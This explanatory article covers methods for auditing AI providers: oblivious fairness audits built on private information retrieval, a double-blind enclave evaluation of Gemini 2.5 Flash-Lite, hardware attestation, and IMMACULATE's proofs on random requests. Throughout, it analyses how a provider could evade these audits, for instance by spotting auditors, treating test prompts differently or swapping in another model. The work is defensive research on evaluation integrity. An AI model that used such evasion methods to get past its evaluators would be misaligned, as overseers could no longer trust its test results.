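An oblivious audit lets the provider see every question but hides which answers the auditor will use. Godinot and colleagues developed one to check whether a classifier treats two groups of people equally. They wanted to prevent selective clean-ups like Meta's in its Ad Library.

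In a conventional audit of 400 applications, 200 from each group, a company can hide a disparity of one percentage point by changing two decisions, since each change moves a group's approval rate by half a percentage point.

The oblivious version has four steps:

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large set of candidate questions.
2. The provider answers all of them and sends the auditor a digital fingerprint of the answers, which prevents it from changing them later.
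3. The auditor picks a random sample and retrieves only those answers, without revealing which ones they are.
4. The auditor calculates the result from the sample.

The third step uses private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique for fetching an entry from a database without revealing which one. Suppose the database has four answers and the auditor wants the third. The auditor sends the list 0, 0, 1, 0 in encrypted form. The provider multiplies each answer by the matching encrypted number and adds up the results, which it can't read. Only the auditor can decrypt the total, which is the third answer.

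The auditor also needs some check questions, for which it already knows how the provider's normal system answers. It could have sent them earlier through the public service, for instance. If the provider alters $m$ of $n$ answers, and the auditor has $k$ check questions, the probability of catching at least one alteration is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{qm}{n}\right)^k.$$

Here $q$ is the probability that the provider can't tell a check question from the others. If it never can, $q$ is 1, and with 20 check questions among 400, the auditor has about a 10% chance of catching a provider that alters two answers and an 88% chance of catching one that alters 40. A provider has to change at least 40 answers to raise its accuracy on a 400-question panel from 70% to 80%, so check questions work much better against this kind of inflation than against a small fairness adjustment.

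The company's uncertainty about the sample makes cheating easier to detect. The sample may by chance look less fair than the whole set, so a company that wants to be confident of passing has to overcorrect. Adding candidate questions doesn't automatically help, because the formula depends on the share of decisions changed. With 2,000 candidates instead of 400, the company would have to change 10 decisions instead of two to remove a disparity of 0.01, but both are 0.5% of the total.

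Godinot and colleagues calculated the effect for a provider that wants to hide half of its unfairness. Under the oblivious audit, the numbers of altered answers they report match those for a provider that hides all of it, which means altering twice the share of answers. With 50 check questions, the chance of detection rose from 68% to 90% for racial disparities in a set of criminal-justice records, but only from 1.5% to 2.8% for a set of social media posts in which one group was very small.

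Retrieval takes little time or bandwidth. Fetching an entry from a 128-megabyte database took 28 milliseconds and less than 300 kilobytes of traffic, and fetching one from an 8-gigabyte database took 3.6 seconds. If a language model's answers averaged 4 kilobytes, 10,000 of them would take about 40 megabytes. Producing 10,000 answers when the auditor wants, say, 500 would be a bigger burden than retrieving them.

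Conditional treatment is a more serious problem because the provider knows that every candidate question belongs to an audit. It can answer all 10,000 with its strong configuration, which adds little to the load of a service that handles millions of requests a day. Only the check questions can then reveal the cheating, and only if the provider treated the auditor as an ordinary customer when it first answered them. Unlike the classifiers in the study, a language model may also answer the same question differently each time, so one mismatch would be weak evidence of cheating.

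An auditor could instead encrypt the questions and have the provider run the model on the encrypted text. The provider would never see the questions, and the two sides wouldn't need to agree on a candidate set. Godinot and colleagues consider this approach stronger but still impractical, because computing on encrypted data is slow and often requires changes to the model.

### The double-blind evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite

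A secure enclave, a hardware-protected environment whose operator can't read what is inside, can hide the questions with much less computation. Outsiders can check what software it runs. On 27 August, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google DeepMind had used an enclave to let outsiders test a model without revealing its weights to them or their prompts to Google.

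| Organisation | What it contributed |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | The weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the code to run them |
| Google Cloud | The enclave, a protected machine with one Nvidia H100 processor |
| MLCommons, the consortium behind MLPerf | Prompts from the reserve set of AILuminate, its safety benchmark |
| AVERI, a non-profit that evaluates AI | Encryption of the prompts, and assessment of the answers |
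| OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software | PySyft, the program that coordinated the two sides |
| Singapore's AI Safety Institute | Its own private prompts, for a second evaluation |

No model had processed the AILuminate prompts. They covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. The Singaporean prompts tested whether the model would produce content harmful in Singapore's context.

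A process called attestation gave both sides evidence that the enclave would protect their secrets. As Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) explain in *Double Blind Evals*, the manufacturer builds secret numbers into each processor, which the processor uses to derive a key for signing messages. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check whether a signature came from a genuine processor. As the enclave starts, it takes a digital fingerprint of each layer of software and signs the fingerprints. Each side compares the fingerprints with those of the software it expects, and sends its data only if they match.

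Each side supplies a random number that must appear in the signed report, so nobody can pass off an old report as new. The report also contains an encryption key that the enclave has just created, which ties the connection to the software both sides checked.

The evaluation procedure has five main steps:

1. One side starts the enclave. It can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers over it.
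2. Both sides request the signed report and check it.
3. The model's owner uploads the weights and the code that runs them, and the evaluator uploads the prompts and any marking code.
4. Each side reviews the other's code. It can black out secret parts of its own code if PySyft's tools confirm that those parts call only approved functions, none of which can send data out.
5. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the results to whoever they agreed should get them.

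According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could see neither the prompts nor the model's responses. A 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had used only the old, public model GPT-2 and part of a public dataset, so neither side risked revealing secrets.

If the protection holds, the provider still hasn't seen the evaluator's prompts after the test, which is a large advantage over testing through an API. The evaluator could reuse the same private prompts for years, with much less need to replace them or put different versions of the test on one scale.

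But the Google pilot fell short of the full procedure. Rewriting the model's code to use only open-source components would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI agreed to proceed even though it couldn't inspect all of the code. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly from its source code to confirm its fingerprint. Both sides relied on Google's services to sign and verify the attestation report.

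That last compromise matters because the usual security argument assumes that the cloud company and the processor's manufacturer won't conspire against the user. Here the cloud company also owned the model, and AVERI wanted to hide the prompts from the model's owner most of all. Nothing suggests that Google looked at them, but the pilot is weaker evidence of secrecy than an evaluation in which someone other than the model's owner operates the hardware and checks the report.

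Trask and colleagues say that the main obstacle is no longer computing cost but the human work of negotiating legal agreements and reviewing code. Larger models are also technically harder to test, because the largest would need many protected machines working together, while Flash-Lite ran on a single processor. The paper gives neither the model's scores nor the number of prompts, so it demonstrates a testing method but adds no information about the model's safety.

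### From the tested model to the one customers get

An enclave can show which model was tested, but not which one customers use. A provider could submit a different model without recognising any prompts, because it knows that anything it sends to the enclave is for testing. For example, Meta could have put its special Arena version of Llama 4 Maverick in an enclave, and the attestation would have been correct even though customers couldn't download that version.

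The provider could narrow this gap by serving all its traffic from enclaves. It would publish a fingerprint of the weights that the evaluators tested, and each customer's software would check for the same fingerprint before sending a request. Cai and colleagues regard this as the most robust defence against secret substitution. Customers would have to trust the hardware manufacturer, and the provider would have to use software that outsiders can inspect, because the attested program could otherwise contain a rule for treating tests differently.

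Cai and colleagues measured the cost with an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model on one H100:

| Measure | Requests at once | Without enclave | With enclave | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output, tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 | 2.9% less |
| Output, tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 | 15.4% less |
| Wait for first token, milliseconds | 64 | 68 | 79 | 16.2% longer |
| Wait for first token, milliseconds | 1 | 65 | 71 | 9.2% longer |

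A busy provider handles many requests at once and charges by the token, so the 2.9% loss is probably the most relevant figure, though it may not apply to much larger models spread over many processors. For the same type of processor, Trask and colleagues cite an overhead below 5%, while Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, cite about 20%. Guo and colleagues also point out that only certain Nvidia processors support this kind of protection, so providers that use other hardware, such as Google's TPUs, would need an expensive redesign.

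Even attestation can reveal who is testing. If only a few customers check the signed report, a provider could send them to the enclave and everyone else to a cheaper server. To prevent this, ordinary customers' software would have to check the report automatically. Trask and colleagues hope for something like the padlock symbol in a web browser, which indicates a secure connection without requiring the user to understand the cryptography.

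### Proofs on random requests

Proving every answer would be very expensive, but a provider saves little money by cheating only occasionally. Guo and colleagues therefore designed IMMACULATE, a system that checks a small random sample of requests. It works as follows:

1. The provider publishes a fingerprint of the full-precision model it promises to serve.
2. With every answer, it sends the customer a fingerprint of the numbers from which its model chose each token.
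3. After receiving an answer, the auditor reveals who it is and asks for a proof.
4. The provider reruns the request with the promised model, making it follow the same choices, and proves how far its numbers differ from the ones recorded earlier.

The order of these steps matters because the provider has to commit to the details of its answer before it learns that anyone will check. It can't run the proper model afterwards and pretend that this model wrote the answer. Comparing distances also allows for the different ways honest providers' computers round numbers. Rounding produces mostly tiny differences, while another model or heavy quantisation produces far more large ones.

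Evidence from a single request can be weak. In the experiments, IMMACULATE caught at least 40% of answers from a smaller substitute model but sometimes as few as 1.3% of those from an 8-bit version. The auditor makes up for this by using many requests, as in the IRIS audit. If a provider cheats on 10% of requests and each dishonest answer has a 1% chance of being detected, the auditor needs about 3,000 requests for a 95% chance of catching at least one. If each dishonest answer has a 40% chance of being detected, the auditor needs about 75.

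Guo and colleagues estimate that fewer than 1 in 100,000 requests to an honest provider would raise a false alarm, though they extrapolated this from tests of only a few thousand requests. Recording the extra numbers reduced the provider's output by no more than 1%. Each proof took 400 to 900 times as long as the original answer, but a service that handles billions of requests could easily produce 3,000 proofs. IMMACULATE avoids enclaves on the graphics processors that run the model, but its prototype produced the proofs inside an enclave on an ordinary processor, so it still relied on protected hardware.

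The calculation assumes that the provider can't distinguish auditors from users. Suppose it gives an 8-bit version to everyone it doesn't recognise as an auditor. If it recognises 90% of the auditor's requests, the auditor receives the 8-bit version on only 10% and needs about 3,000 requests. If it recognises 99%, the auditor needs about 30,000. If it recognises them all, the auditor can't detect the substitution with any number of requests.

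Real customers could make this assumption safer. Every customer receives the fingerprint with the answer, so an auditor could ask volunteers to request proofs for answers they got during their normal work. Their original queries would be ordinary traffic, and the provider would have no sign beforehand that anyone was going to check them. The provider would have to keep its records long enough for customers to request proofs.

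If the fingerprint in these proofs matched the one from a double-blind evaluation, outsiders would have good evidence that customers were getting the model that evaluators had tested. But a provider could treat testers better while using the same weights, by letting the model reason for longer or adding hidden instructions. To rule that out, the provider would also have to commit to the instructions and reasoning limits it uses for each request.
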